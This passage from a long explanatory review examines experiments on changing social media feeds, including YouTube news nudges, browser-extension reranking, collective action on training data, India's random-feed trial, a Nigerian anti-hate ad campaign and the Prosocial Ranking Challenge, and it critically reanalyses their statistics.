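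Other audits looked at political bias. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) concluded that, at least since the 2019 changes, what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences, and that recommendations have a moderating influence if they have any. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* found that recommendations still leaned toward the viewer's politics. When an automated account had a very right-wing history, its top recommendation was left-wing or very left-wing only 8.3% of the time. These findings can both be true, because recommendations can lean toward a viewer's politics and still be milder than what the viewer would choose. Both audits describe YouTube after the 2019 changes, so they reveal little about how much those changes achieved.

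### Adding news to a watch history

*Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different problem. Most people go to YouTube for entertainment, so it learns to recommend entertainment and little news, and it tends to give partisans news from their own side. The researchers changed one of the inputs to the ranking but not the ranking itself.

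The researchers began with 8,600 sock puppets, automated browsers that imitate users. Each puppet replayed the watch history of a real American and then played extra news videos from 39 outlets that Ad Fontes Media, a company that rates news sources, had scored as reliable and politically balanced. One extra video multiplied the share of news in the puppet's recommendations by 1.27, and 20 multiplied it by 2.9. The effect also grew with the number of extra videos relative to the length of the history. Since a real person's history keeps growing, the researchers decided to add videos at regular intervals.

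They then ran a four-week experiment between November 2022 and January 2023. The polling company YouGov recruited 2,142 American adults who used YouTube more than once a week and asked them to install a browser extension. In the first week the extension only recorded what YouTube recommended and what people watched. For the next two weeks it treated three randomly assigned groups differently:

- For the first group, it played a recent news video in the background every ten minutes while the browser was open. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning channel, two from centrist channels and one from a right-leaning channel.
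- The second group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, with a button leading to YouTube's news section.
- The control group used YouTube as usual.

In the fourth week the extension went back to recording only. The analysis covers the 1,188 participants who watched enough videos, 430 of them in the first group. The table shows news as a percentage of all videos.

| Group | Recommended, week 1 | Recommended, weeks 2–3 | Watched, week 1 | Watched, weeks 2–3 |
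|---|---|---|---|---|
| News added to history | 7.9 | 16.4 | 4.5 | 18.7 |
| Banner | 8.9 | 7.7 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Control | 8.3 | 7.7 | 4.2 | 3.6 |

After adjusting for people's backgrounds and earlier viewing, Yu and colleagues found that the first group watched 1.01 more news videos per active day than the control group. The average in week 1 had been only about 0.4. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) reanalyzed the public data and found that the share of news rose by 12 percentage points in the feed and 16.3 points in viewing. That is 1.36 points of viewing for each point in the feed, so people evidently did not just scroll past the extra news.

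The recommendations also became less one-sided. On a scale where 0 is neutral and positive numbers are conservative, the average slant of YouTube's recommendations to very conservative participants fell from 0.35 to 0.24. For very liberal participants, it moved from −0.13 to −0.02. People still picked videos closer to their own politics than the average recommendation. After the treatment, the videos very conservative participants watched had an average slant of 0.46.

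The banner had no measurable effect, perhaps because most participants already agreed that news was important. Only 12.7% of those who saw it clicked the button. Adding news did not make people watch more political videos from non-news channels. It also did not reduce their viewing of extremist or conspiracy channels, so it was no substitute for YouTube's demotion of videos. Nor did it reduce time on YouTube, which matters for whether a platform would adopt it.

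Yu and colleagues also found no effect on affective polarization, political participation, the accuracy of people's beliefs or support for democratic norms. This null result is weaker than the results on viewing because it doesn't rely on random assignment. The researchers related survey answers to how much news each person had watched, and people who choose to watch more news differ in other ways too. The experiment also had only 1,188 participants, almost certainly too few to detect a shift in affective polarization of 0.03 standard deviations, which is what Levy's Facebook subscriptions produced.

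### Reordering recommendations on the user's side

A browser extension can also rearrange YouTube's recommendations before the user sees them. YouTube's ranking stays the same, but the user clicks on different videos, and those clicks influence what YouTube recommends next. *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds* (Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak, May 2026) tested this with 1,000 sock puppets in each of 18 conditions. The puppets were not signed in, but their browsers kept the cookies that let YouTube personalize its recommendations.

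Each puppet first watched about 100 videos, of which none, a quarter or half were harmful. In each of the 30 rounds that followed, a classifier used the titles and descriptions of the recommended videos to estimate how likely each was to be harmful. For one set of puppets, "downranking" sorted the list so that the videos most likely to be harmful came last. For a second set, "replacement" swapped harmful videos for random harmless ones. A third set saw the original list. Each puppet then watched one video from its list and was more likely to choose one near the top.

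The researchers counted harmful videos in the list YouTube sent, before any rearranging, so a fall in that count means YouTube's own recommendations changed. The table shows how many percentage points the harmful share of homepage recommendations changed over the 30 rounds.

| Harmful share of initial history | No intervention | Replacement | Downranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +2.5 | +2.3 | +0.8 |
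| 25% | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| 50% | −1.7 | −2.2 | −3.1 |

At the end, harmful videos made up 8.48% of homepage recommendations without an intervention, 8.13% with Replacement and 7.00% with Downranking, so Downranking cut the harmful share by about a sixth. In the up-next list, Downranking lowered the share from 0.93% to 0.64%.

Surprisingly, Replacement did worse even though it removed the harmful videos completely. Li and colleagues suggest that the random substitutes added noise to the puppet's history. With Downranking, the puppet mostly watched harmless videos that YouTube had already chosen for it, which gave YouTube a clearer signal.

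The study covered three types of harm: physical harm (such as self-injury, eating disorders and dangerous stunts), sexual content, and hate and harassment. Neither intervention had a statistically significant effect on any single type. Li and colleagues attribute the overall improvement mainly to a fall in physical harm, but their figures don't establish this, because they are each type's share of the harmful recommendations, and these shares always add up to 100%. Among puppets with clean histories, physical harm's share of harmful homepage recommendations fell by about the same amount with no intervention (from 69% to 54%) as with Downranking (from 72% to 56%). The simpler explanation is that Downranking reduced all three types by roughly the same proportion.

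Both interventions ran in all 30 rounds, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would have lasted after they stopped. The puppets also had no tastes of their own, whereas a person who wants to see a dangerous stunt may scroll down to find it.

### How large a group has to be

One person's watch history can change that person's feed, but a group that wants to change everyone's recommendations has to alter the model that the platform trains on everyone's data. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how large such a group must be.

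In their model, a firm trains a classifier on data from many people, and a fraction α of them form a group. The members all add a signal to their data, such as a hidden watermark in a video, and pair it with a label they want, such as "high quality". The group's success rate S is the probability that the trained classifier gives this label to a new item that carries the signal. If the firm trains the best possible classifier, the main theorem guarantees that

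S ≥ 1 − Δ × ξ × (1 − α)/α.

Here ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the fraction of ordinary data that already carries the signal. Δ measures how far the group's label trails the most likely label on such data, and it is never more than 1. Rearranging the formula gives a group size that is sufficient for a chosen success rate:

α = Δξ/(1 − S + Δξ).

Suppose a platform has a million contributors and the signal already appears in one ordinary item in a thousand, so ξ = 0.001. In the worst case for the group, Δ = 1. For a success rate of 90%, the formula gives 0.001/(0.1 + 0.001), or about 0.99% of contributors, so about 9,900 people are enough. They supply 9,900 items with the signal, ten times the roughly 990 that everyone else supplies. If the signal were already in a tenth of ordinary items, the same guarantee would require half the contributors.

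Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers, using a language model trained to list each person's skills. When the group inserted a rare character and changed the skill label, it succeeded with fewer than 125 résumés, less than 0.5% of the training data. The group needed about 1% to 5% of the data, depending on the skill, when it could change only the text, and it could not reliably make its skill the model's top prediction.

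These small numbers apply to groups that want something unusual. People trying to repair a harm usually want the model to stop using a pattern that is common in everyone's data, such as the tendency of angry posts to draw comments. In the paper's separate theorem for erasing a signal, the sufficient group size grows with how much the signal helps predict the label.

Later work has extended the idea to recommenders. In experiments with a model that suggests songs for playlists, *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) found that a group controlling only 60 playlists could get a song recommended up to 25 times as often as it appeared in the training data. Recommendations of other songs hardly changed, which helps the group's relations with other listeners but also shows that the effect was narrow. *CoSimRec* (2026) found that success varied with the dataset and the recommender,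 and that coordinated activity worked when it matched the signals the ranking rewarded. *Sync or Sink* (2025) shows that poor coordination and competition between groups can also reduce success.

### Whether the signals have to continue forever

One objection to repairs of this kind is that the platform still maximizes engagement, so its recommendations will revert once the added signals stop. The theorem partly supports this objection, because if a firm retrains its model on fresh data after the group has left, α is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. Li and colleagues' puppets also show that a clean history doesn't protect users for long, since without an intervention the puppets' homepages became more harmful over the 30 rounds.

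The fourth week of the watch-history experiment is a more direct test. News made up 19.0% of recommendations that week, more than during the treatment. News viewing fell from 18.7% to 8.7% of videos watched, still about twice the level of the first week. Participants watched 0.25 more news videos per active day than the control group, about a quarter of the earlier effect. Christmas and New Year may explain part of the drop, since there is less news then and people may be less inclined to watch it.

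So the effect outlasted the signals, but one week may have been too short to see the recommendations change back. The added videos were presumably still in people's histories. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system* found that the up-next list stopped reflecting a partisan history after about 30 videos of a different kind, while the homepage changed more gradually. Participants in the watch-history experiment averaged at most about 24 videos a week in the browser that recorded them, so many would not have reached 30 before the experiment ended.

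The daily data also suggest that people's own viewing would not have kept YouTube recommending news. A one-point rise in the news share of recommendations was followed by a 0.16-point rise in viewing, but a one-point rise in viewing was followed by only a 0.02-point rise in recommendations. Yu and colleagues call this a reinforcing loop, but at these rates each cycle would preserve less than 1% of the original increase.

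Sometimes, though, a platform has good reason to keep recommending what someone added. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that wanted people to use it less late at night. Between 1 and 5 a.m. each night for a week, it boosted the scores of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. The researchers think many users liked celebrity videos and had been seeing too few of them. According to them, the campaign gave the recommender data on this preference, and it then showed those users more celebrity videos.

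The objection therefore holds for added material that people find less engaging than what it displaces, but not for material they turn out to like. Material they like may do nothing for the original problem, though, as the sleep campaign showed. YouTube's demotion also needs upkeep, because the raters and models have to keep up with new videos. But YouTube does that work itself, and viewers don't have to install anything.

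## Hateful posts in India and Nigeria: a reordered feed and an added video

Hateful posts are a hard case for either repair because some of the people who see them want to see them. Two very large experiments have tried to reduce them. In India, an economist replaced the personalized feed of a TikTok-like app with a random one. In Nigeria, researchers left X's feed unchanged and bought advertising space for a video in which celebrities asked people to stop posting hate.

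### A random feed in India

For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian platform of about 200 million users, given the pseudonym TipTop. Most users scroll through a feed of images and videos by influencers and forward the ones they like to friends on WhatsApp. They rarely follow each other, so the feed depends almost entirely on the algorithm's estimate of each person's tastes.

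The algorithm represents each user and each post as a list of numbers, and ranks posts by how well their lists match the user's. It learns the user's list from what that person engaged with before. For about 2 million randomly chosen users, TipTop replaced this list with random numbers centred on the average user's list. The same software then ranked posts as if each of these users had roughly average tastes. Another 6 million users kept the ordinary feed as a control group. Unlike the volunteers in the Facebook election experiments, these users had agreed to such tests only through the terms of service and did not know they were in one.

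The random feed ran from 10 February 2023 to the end of the year. The published results cover the first month for 231,814 active users of the Hindi version, 63,041 of whom had the random feed.

To measure toxicity, Kalra extracted the text from about 20 million posts and scored it with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely a comment is to make someone leave a discussion. Posts scoring above 0.2 counted as toxic, a category broader than hate because it includes sexist, homophobic and merely rude posts. Most of the toxic political posts were anti-Muslim, and users of the random feed viewed and shared fewer of those too.

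| Average per user in the first month | Ordinary feed | Random feed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts viewed | 246.7 | 211.2 | −14% |
| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | 13.8 | −27% |
| Posts shared | 18.4 | 12.0 | −35% |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | 0.38 | −20% |
| Hours on TipTop | 7.1 | 4.6 | −36% |

Half of the fall in toxic views came from people viewing fewer posts of every kind. The other half came from toxic posts making up a smaller share of what people viewed, 6.5% instead of 7.6%.

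The result depends on the threshold for counting a post as toxic. Perspective's ratings matched students' labels only moderately on a sample of posts, and Kalra chose a low threshold to miss few toxic posts. The toxic share of the average user's feed fell by 9% at a threshold of 0.2 and by about 5% at 0.3, but rose by about 10% at 0.4, which only about 0.3% of viewed posts exceeded. Kalra describes the results at all thresholds as consistent, but the result at 0.4 is in the opposite direction. The random feed reduced mildly toxic material but may not have reduced the most toxic posts.

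Losing more than a third of users' time would deter most companies. Kalra estimates that giving everyone the random feed would cost TipTop about 4 million rupees (roughly $48,000) in advertising revenue in the first month. That estimate seems to be based on the fall in posts viewed. If revenue fell in proportion to time on the app instead, the loss would be more than twice as large.

### A celebrity video in Nigeria

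Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, tested a counterweight on X. They used a language model trained on Nigerian posts to find accounts that had posted, reposted or liked at least two posts attacking a Nigerian ethnic group. They checked 50 of these accounts by hand and found that about 80% had clearly engaged in ethnic hate.

Their preregistered trial had two arms, with 73,136 users in the final analysis. One arm could receive the video as an advertisement for 20 weeks, from 29 November 2023 to 17 April 2024, and the other did not get it. The researchers randomized whole clusters of users who often mentioned each other, then switched each person's assignment with a probability of 18%. This left some people in each arm with many contacts in the other, so that the researchers could look for effects that spread between users.

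In the 42-second video, seven musicians, actors and comedians from several ethnic groups told viewers that "posting hate towards other ethnic groups is not right" and that it contributes to violence. Because the video was a paid advertisement, it did not have to outscore hateful posts. But X's advertising system determined who would see it, and it reached only 17,650 people, or 45.8% of the treatment group, who received it an average of about 52 times each.

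Hate posts fell by 2.5% in the treatment group relative to the control group (p = 0.032). If the video had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time. Original hate posts fell by 1.3% and hate reposts by 2.6%. If the whole effect came from the people who received the video, their hate posts fell by about 5.5%.

It is less clear whether the video made people less hateful. The treatment group's total posting fell by 4.6%, more than its hate posts did, although the difference between the two falls is not statistically significant. The campaign may therefore have led people to post less of everything. An advertisement that appears 52 times could have that effect by annoying people. The control group saw no substitute advertisement. Showing it one about an unrelated subject would have helped to separate the effect of the message from the effect of repetition.

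Jahani and colleagues report that about 75% of the effect persisted over the four months from May to August 2024. They estimated this from all participants, using how much of the change in each person's hate posts during the campaign remained afterwards, rather than by comparing the two arms after the campaign. Most of those changes had nothing to do with the video, because people post more or less for many reasons. The 75% is therefore right only if a change caused by the video fades at the same rate as any other change.

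The effect was clearest among frequent posters whose posts were less often hateful. Hateful posts fell by 3.2% among users whose share of hateful posts had been below the median, but there was no significant effect among those above it.

#### Effects on other users

Participants with many treated contacts posted no less hate than those with few. The treatment's effect had little opportunity to spread between participants, because only 3.39% of the accounts they reposted belonged to other participants.

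The researchers also studied 400 people outside the trial whose posts participants had often reposted. If 100 accounts used to repost one of these people, then for each additional account in the treatment group, participants reposted that person's hateful posts 2.9% less, and people outside the trial reposted them 2.1% less (p = 0.075). Jahani and colleagues extrapolate to the actual number of treated accounts and estimate an average reduction of about 53%.

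The 53% figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the trial. Treated users cut their own hate reposts by only 2.6%, so something would have had to multiply the effect about twentyfold. The suggested explanation is that X's ranking shows a post to fewer people when it gets fewer reposts. This is plausible, and it would mean that a counterweight had changed what the ranking promoted without anyone changing the formula. But the researchers had no access to the ranking. They inferred its role partly from finding no sign that treated users had broken chains of reposts, which was a competing explanation. When they used a measure of exposure that gave more weight to more hateful posts, both effects on reposts shrank to less than 1% and were no longer significant. An indirect effect may well exist, but 53% is probably far too high.

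#### The cost

The campaign cost about $7,500 a month. Jahani and colleagues estimate that this is 71% cheaper than content moderation for each percentage point of hate removed. They assume that X spends $50,000 a month on moderation in Nigeria and removes 5% of hate speech, a figure that comes from disclosures about Facebook. The percentages are also not comparable, because the 5% refers to all hate speech on a platform, while the campaign's 2.5% refers only to posts by the people it targeted, a small fraction of X's roughly 3 million Nigerian users.

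The cost per post is a more direct estimate. Participants averaged 3.9 hate posts a month before the campaign, so a 2.5% reduction is about 0.1 posts per person. Across the roughly 38,000 people in the treatment group, that is about 3,800 fewer hate posts a month, at $2 each. The true cost may be higher, because the trial measured percentage changes on a scale that gives less weight to the few people who post the most hate.

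### Why the two effects cannot be ranked

The 20% reduction from changing the feed and the 2.5% reduction from adding a video don't show that changing the feed works better, because the trials differed in country, platform and outcome. Kalra counted toxic posts that people viewed or forwarded, mostly to private chats, while Jahani and colleagues counted hateful posts that people published or reposted on X. The Indian sample consisted of ordinary active users, and the Nigerian sample consisted of people with a record of engaging with hate. The absolute reductions were similar. The random feed reduced toxic sharing by 0.09 posts per person per month, and the video reduced hate posts by about 0.1. The percentages differ so much mainly because the Nigerian participants started from a level about eight times as high.

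The experiments were also designed to answer different questions. Kalra changed what people saw and then let them respond, by sharing, searching or leaving. This shows the effects of turning off personalization, including the side effects. It does not show what would be lost by removing toxic posts alone, because the random feed also disrupted the supply of greetings, devotional images and jokes that people had come for. TipTop would not target toxic posts directly because it feared being accused of political bias. A ranking change can be that specific, though, as in the experiment with hostile political posts on X described in The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. Because only 1% of users had the random feed, influencers had no reason to change what they made.

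The Nigerian video was meant to change users, while the ranking of hateful posts stayed the same. The trial can show whether people who are sent such a message post less hate. It did not measure how much hate they saw or whether they felt less hostile to other ethnic groups.

### Whether demand limits what a ranking change can do

One argument against repairing the feed is that it is not the main problem. An engagement-based ranking learns what people want, and some want hateful posts. If a platform stops supplying them, those people will search for them, share more of the few they find, or go to another app. Kalra largely takes this view. The best evidence comes from dividing users into five groups by how toxic their feeds were before the experiment. The table compares the groups with the least and most toxic feeds, giving the monthly average for the ordinary feed first and the random feed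 second.

| | Least toxic feeds before | Most toxic feeds before |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts viewed | 9.6 → 12.9 (+35%) | 37.6 → 19.0 (−49%) |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.33 → 0.34 (not significant) | 0.72 → 0.48 (−34%) |
| All posts viewed | 227 → 228 (not significant) | 329 → 252 (−23%) |
| Hours on TipTop | 4.6 → 3.5 (−25%) | 7.4 → 5.3 (−28%) |

People with the least toxic feeds saw a third more toxic posts but did not share measurably more of them, so seeing more toxic posts was not enough to make people share more. Among people with the most toxic feeds, toxic shares fell by less than toxic views. Across all users, the average ratio of toxic shares to toxic views rose from 4.0% to 4.7%, even though people shared a smaller fraction of all the posts they saw. Someone who likes to forward one angry post a day can still do so when the feed contains two of them instead of five.

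Some users may also have turned to other apps. In a survey after the experiment, users who had started with more toxic feeds reported spending more time on other video apps if they had been given the random feed (p = 0.06). If they found the same posts there, the improvement on TipTop overstates the benefit to society. Kalra concludes that regulation would have to cover several platforms at once.

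Kalra also built a model to estimate how much the feed influences people. In the model, the toxic share of what a person forwards (s) depends on the toxic share of the feed (q) and the person's own taste for toxic posts (t):

s = q^θ × t^(1 − θ).

θ (theta) is the feed's influence on what people forward, on a scale from 0, where they follow only their own taste, to 1, where they follow only the feed. Kalra estimates it at 0.16. If someone's feed and taste are both 10% toxic, halving the toxic share of the feed to 5% would reduce the toxic share of the posts they forward only to about 9%.

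This estimate is weaker support for the argument than it looks. The model assumes that tastes are fixed, so it cannot show that they are. Kalra also could not estimate θ from random assignment alone and had to assume that the feed already matched each person's taste before the experiment.

Several of the experiment's results count against the demand argument. The users with the most toxic feeds cut their toxic sharing by 34%, about two-thirds as much as their toxic viewing fell. Their sharing would not have fallen if people simply found what they wanted regardless of the feed. They also did not use search to get around the change. Treated users searched about 15% more per post viewed, but that figure includes searches for anything, and the increase was not significantly larger among people with toxic feeds. Posts found by searching were only 0.01% of the posts people viewed and 0.004% of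 those they shared.

The drop in time spent on the app has more than one possible explanation. *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (Kalra, 2026) attributes the fall in toxic exposure mainly to people with a strong interest in toxic posts using TipTop less. But in the group with the most toxic feeds, the toxic share of viewed posts fell by about a third while total viewing fell by 23%, so the milder mix accounted for more of the fall in exposure. The group with the least toxic feeds also spent a quarter less time on the app, despite getting more toxic posts, so a shortage of toxic posts cannot explain its decline. People were probably bored by a feed that no longer suited them, and a ranking that removed only toxic posts might reduce time on the app much less.

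In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to that. They used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on the platforms, so toxic posts seem to hold some users' attention. But participants' own posts also became less toxic, which is hard to explain if behaviour depends only on fixed tastes.

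One month is a short time to change people's tastes. Kalra's survey of 8,387 users began after the random feed had run for months and found no difference in political attitudes. But the reported questions were about wealth taxes and affirmative action, which are not closely related to hostility toward Muslims.

Users' demand for toxic posts therefore limits how much a ranking change can reduce toxic sharing, but the change still has an effect. In Kalra's simulations, making 60% of the feed random for the users most inclined toward toxic posts reduced toxic sharing mainly by changing what they shared. At 80% or more, the reduction came mainly from people using the app less. The alternative is to try to change the demand itself, as the Nigerian campaign did with its video. The users who post hate most often matter most here, but the video had no measurable effect on users whose share of hateful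 posts was above the median.

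## Both repairs in one experiment: the Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Unlike the trials in India and Nigeria, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge lets us compare the two repairs directly. Stray and colleagues reordered the feeds of some American volunteers, added news to the feeds of others, and asked both groups the same questions. The experiment ran on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, spanning the presidential election of 5 November.

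### How the experiment worked

Market research companies showed a screening survey to more than 250,000 people to find volunteers who used at least one of the three sites on a desktop computer. Recruitment cost over $400,000. About 17,000 people installed a browser extension, and the analysis covers the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey.

When a participant opened a feed, the extension fetched the first 30 to 50 posts and sent their text to the researchers' server, which returned an altered list. Advertisements and posts without text stayed where they were. For the control group, the server returned the list unaltered after the same delay, so slower loading cannot explain any difference between the groups.

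Participants answered a survey when they joined, another in the week before the election (5,700 people) and a third in January, before the inauguration (3,739 people). Stray and colleagues compared the change in each treated group's answers with the change in the control group's. They found no sign that the treatments affected who kept answering.

### The five altered feeds

Each participant had a one in seven chance of getting each altered feed and a two in seven chance of joining the control group. The researchers chose the two reordering feeds themselves, and the other three came from a competition.

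| Arm of the experiment | What happened to the feed | Kind of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Posts and comments sorted by constructive qualities | Changed ranking |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | The same, with points deducted for hostile qualities | Changed ranking |
| Add News | News posts inserted, up to 15% of the feed | Counterweight |
| Diverse Approval | Political posts replaced with ones likely to appeal to both parties | Mixed |
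| Challenging Stereotypes | The most political fifth of posts replaced with politically surprising ones | Mixed |

Most of these feeds draw on bridging-based ranking, which favours posts valued by people who usually disagree with each other. An engagement ranking, by contrast, can put a post at the top because one group loves it, even if everyone else hates it. X uses the bridging principle to select Community Notes, the corrections that users write for other people's posts, and Meta has used it as a signal for ranking comments.

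Diverse Approval applied the idea most directly. A language model rated each candidate post from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican would find it, then did the same for an average Democrat. The lower of the two ratings was the post's bridging score. A post rated 5 for Republicans and 1 for Democrats would score 1. A post rated 3 for both has the same average but would score 3, just enough to qualify. No actual Republicans or Democrats rated the posts, and the researchers did not systematically check the model's ratings.

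The two reordering arms looked at how people had written a post and ignored who might approve of it. They used classifiers from Perspective, the Google tool that Kalra used to measure toxicity in India. Uprank Bridging sorted posts by the average of six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, compassion, respect, curiosity and a sense of shared interests. The other reordering arm used the formula

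score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity.

"Bridging" is the same average of six qualities. "Persuasion" covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and language that casts people as outsiders, while "toxicity" covers insults, threats and similar attacks. Suppose an angry post with a moving personal story gets 0.5 for bridging, 0.6 for persuasion and 0.4 for toxicity. Its score is 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0. A bland but polite post with 0.3 for bridging and 0 for the other two scores 0.3, so the formula with deductions ranks it above the angry post, which Uprank Bridging would put first.

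In both reordering arms, the average post moved about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50. A random shuffle would move each post a third of the list's length on average, so almost none of the platform's order remained within each batch.

Add News took posts from 95 outlets that the rating services NewsGuard and Ad Fontes considered reliable. A quarter of the sampling weight went to left-leaning outlets, half to moderate ones and a quarter to right-leaning ones. Software then picked posts on topics similar to those already in the person's feed, and these appeared in reserved slots. The paper's main text groups Add News with the arms that replace political posts, but according to the paper's detailed description, the arm deleted nothing. If so, it was a pure counterweight that pushed other posts further down.

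Challenging Stereotypes added posts such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California, or a Democratic politician's rejection of reparations for slavery. Its designers hoped to correct the common belief that people in the other party are more extreme and more alike than they are. Like Diverse Approval, it removed posts the platform had chosen and added others in their place, so its results can't separate the effects of the two repairs.

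### Effects on polarization

Across all five arms, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations (p < 0.05). The index used to measure it combined people's 0-to-100 ratings of each party's voters with how comfortable they were having friends from each party. The gap between the two ratings narrowed by about 1.5 points from an average of about 40, a change that on its own is significant only at the 10% level. About half of the fall in the index came from people feeling cooler toward their own party, which is not what most people have in mind when they hope for less polarization.

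The table gives the results by arm. Polarization and user experience are in standard deviations, and the last three columns show the change in minutes per day. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| Arm | Polarization | User experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
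| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |

The better of the two changed rankings reduced polarization by 0.042 and the counterweight reduced it by 0.044. These similar estimates don't establish that the repairs are equally effective, because each has a margin of error of about 0.033. A rough calculation from the published standard errors, allowing for the shared control group, suggests that either repair could be more effective by up to about 0.04, which is about as large as either effect. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* acknowledges that the experiment lacked the statistical power to tell the arms apart.

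Uprank Bridging produced only about a third of the reduction that the related arm did, and Stray and colleagues suggest that demoting outrage may be important. But they could not statistically distinguish these two arms either.

The overall result could also be a fluke. The team registered ten primary outcomes in advance. If the outcomes were independent and there were no real effects, there would be a 40% chance that at least one reached p < 0.05. A fluke is less likely here because four of the five feeds were designed to reduce polarization, and the estimate was negative in all five arms. Levy's subscriptions also had an effect of about this size.

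### Costs for users and platforms

The survey asked participants whether, on each site in the past two weeks, they had learned something useful, had a meaningful connection with someone, had a negative experience, or seen content they considered bad for the world. Stray and colleagues combined the answers into an index of user experience, which fell by 0.038 standard deviations across all arms. Most of the fall came from the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes arms.

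User experience fell by 0.068 under Add News, the counterweight, and by 0.016 under the reordering arm that demoted toxic posts, where the change was not significant. Stray and colleagues do not report a direct test of this difference, but their standard errors suggest that it is probably too large to be due to chance. The two repairs reduced polarization by a similar amount, and their effect on user experience is the clearest contrast between them in the experiment.

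The cause may be the news itself rather than the fact that it was added to the feed. Bad news makes people feel worse, and there was plenty of political news in the autumn of 2024. Stray and colleagues also suggest that posts from unfamiliar accounts may have displaced posts that people valued. Diverse Approval is evidence against this second explanation, because it also inserted posts from accounts people did not follow, with no measurable loss. Some of the loss may be avoidable, since the team had no real chance to test its feeds on users and improve them before the experiment.

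The effects on time spent are harder to interpret. Stray and colleagues report that across all arms, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. These figures are nearly identical to those for the two reordering arms combined, whereas a simple average of the five arms would give an increase of only about 0.13 minutes on X. The likely reason for the discrepancy is that the analysis matched people by the date their treatment began, and most of the control group had the reordering arms' September date, while the other arms began in October. The figures for all arms therefore seem to describe only the reordering arms, and the results by arm are a better guide.

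Participants spent about 3 minutes a day on X in the browser, so the extra 0.48 minutes in the reordering arm with demotion was an increase of about 16%. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by about 17%. Time on Facebook fell by roughly 5% to 8% in the other four arms. Stray and colleagues do not know why the platforms responded differently. They conclude that a platform's existing ranking is not always the best available compromise between profit and social benefit. The increase on X supports this, although they measured minutes rather than advertising revenue, and only on desktop computers.

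### Outcomes that did not change

The altered feeds had no measurable effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other party's support for violence. Participants did become slightly more trusting of people in general, by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

News knowledge did not improve either, even in the Add News group, which got extra news. This is surprising because the designers of Add News aimed to inform people rather than reduce polarization. The test used five recent political headlines, some of which the researchers had made false. The Add News group's estimated change was −0.089 standard deviations, and the margin of error rules out an improvement of more than about 0.04.

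One possible reason is that the headlines came from the top stories on Google News, which people could hear about almost anywhere during a presidential campaign. The inserted posts matched topics already in each person's feed, so they may have added little about the events in the quiz. Yu and colleagues' experiment on YouTube also increased news consumption without making people's beliefs more accurate.

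### What the extension could not change

The extension did not work on phones, where most people use social media. Participants spent an average of about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites in the browser, while half reported spending more than 90 minutes a day on social media. The altered feeds were a small part of what most of them saw on social media, which probably helps explain the small effects.

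A more important limit for comparing the repairs is that the platforms had already selected the posts. If X still considered roughly 1,500 candidates per request, as in 2023, a batch of 50 was about 3% of them. A thoughtful post in 51st place could not benefit from the new ranking, and someone who read the whole batch saw the same posts as without the extension, in a different order. This selection matters because *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that Twitter's ranking selected more emotional, partisan and hostile posts than a chronological feed did, beyond what users' choices of whom to follow could explain.

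So none of the five arms replaced the engagement objective. The reordering arms applied a different objective at the last step, to a batch of posts the platform had already selected for engagement. A platform owner who used the same formula on all 1,500 candidates could change the feed much more. Add News did not face this restriction because its posts came from outside the batch. The comparison may therefore understate what a changed ranking can do.

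The changed rankings had other advantages. They also sorted comments, while Add News altered only the main feeds. They began on 6 September, whereas Add News started on 5 October on X and Reddit and on 21 October on Facebook, eight days before the pre-election survey opened. The researchers did not try to match the strength of the two repairs, so the near tie on polarization is weak evidence about which would do better at full strength.

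The effect may also depend on X. When Stray and colleagues excluded everyone who had used X before the treatments began, the fall in polarization shrank to 0.015 and was no longer significant. When they excluded only people who had used X for more than five minutes a week, the fall was 0.027. The first result is uncertain because the sample was smaller, but it gives some reason to doubt that the same changes would work on Facebook or Reddit alone.

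### Demoting hostile posts on X

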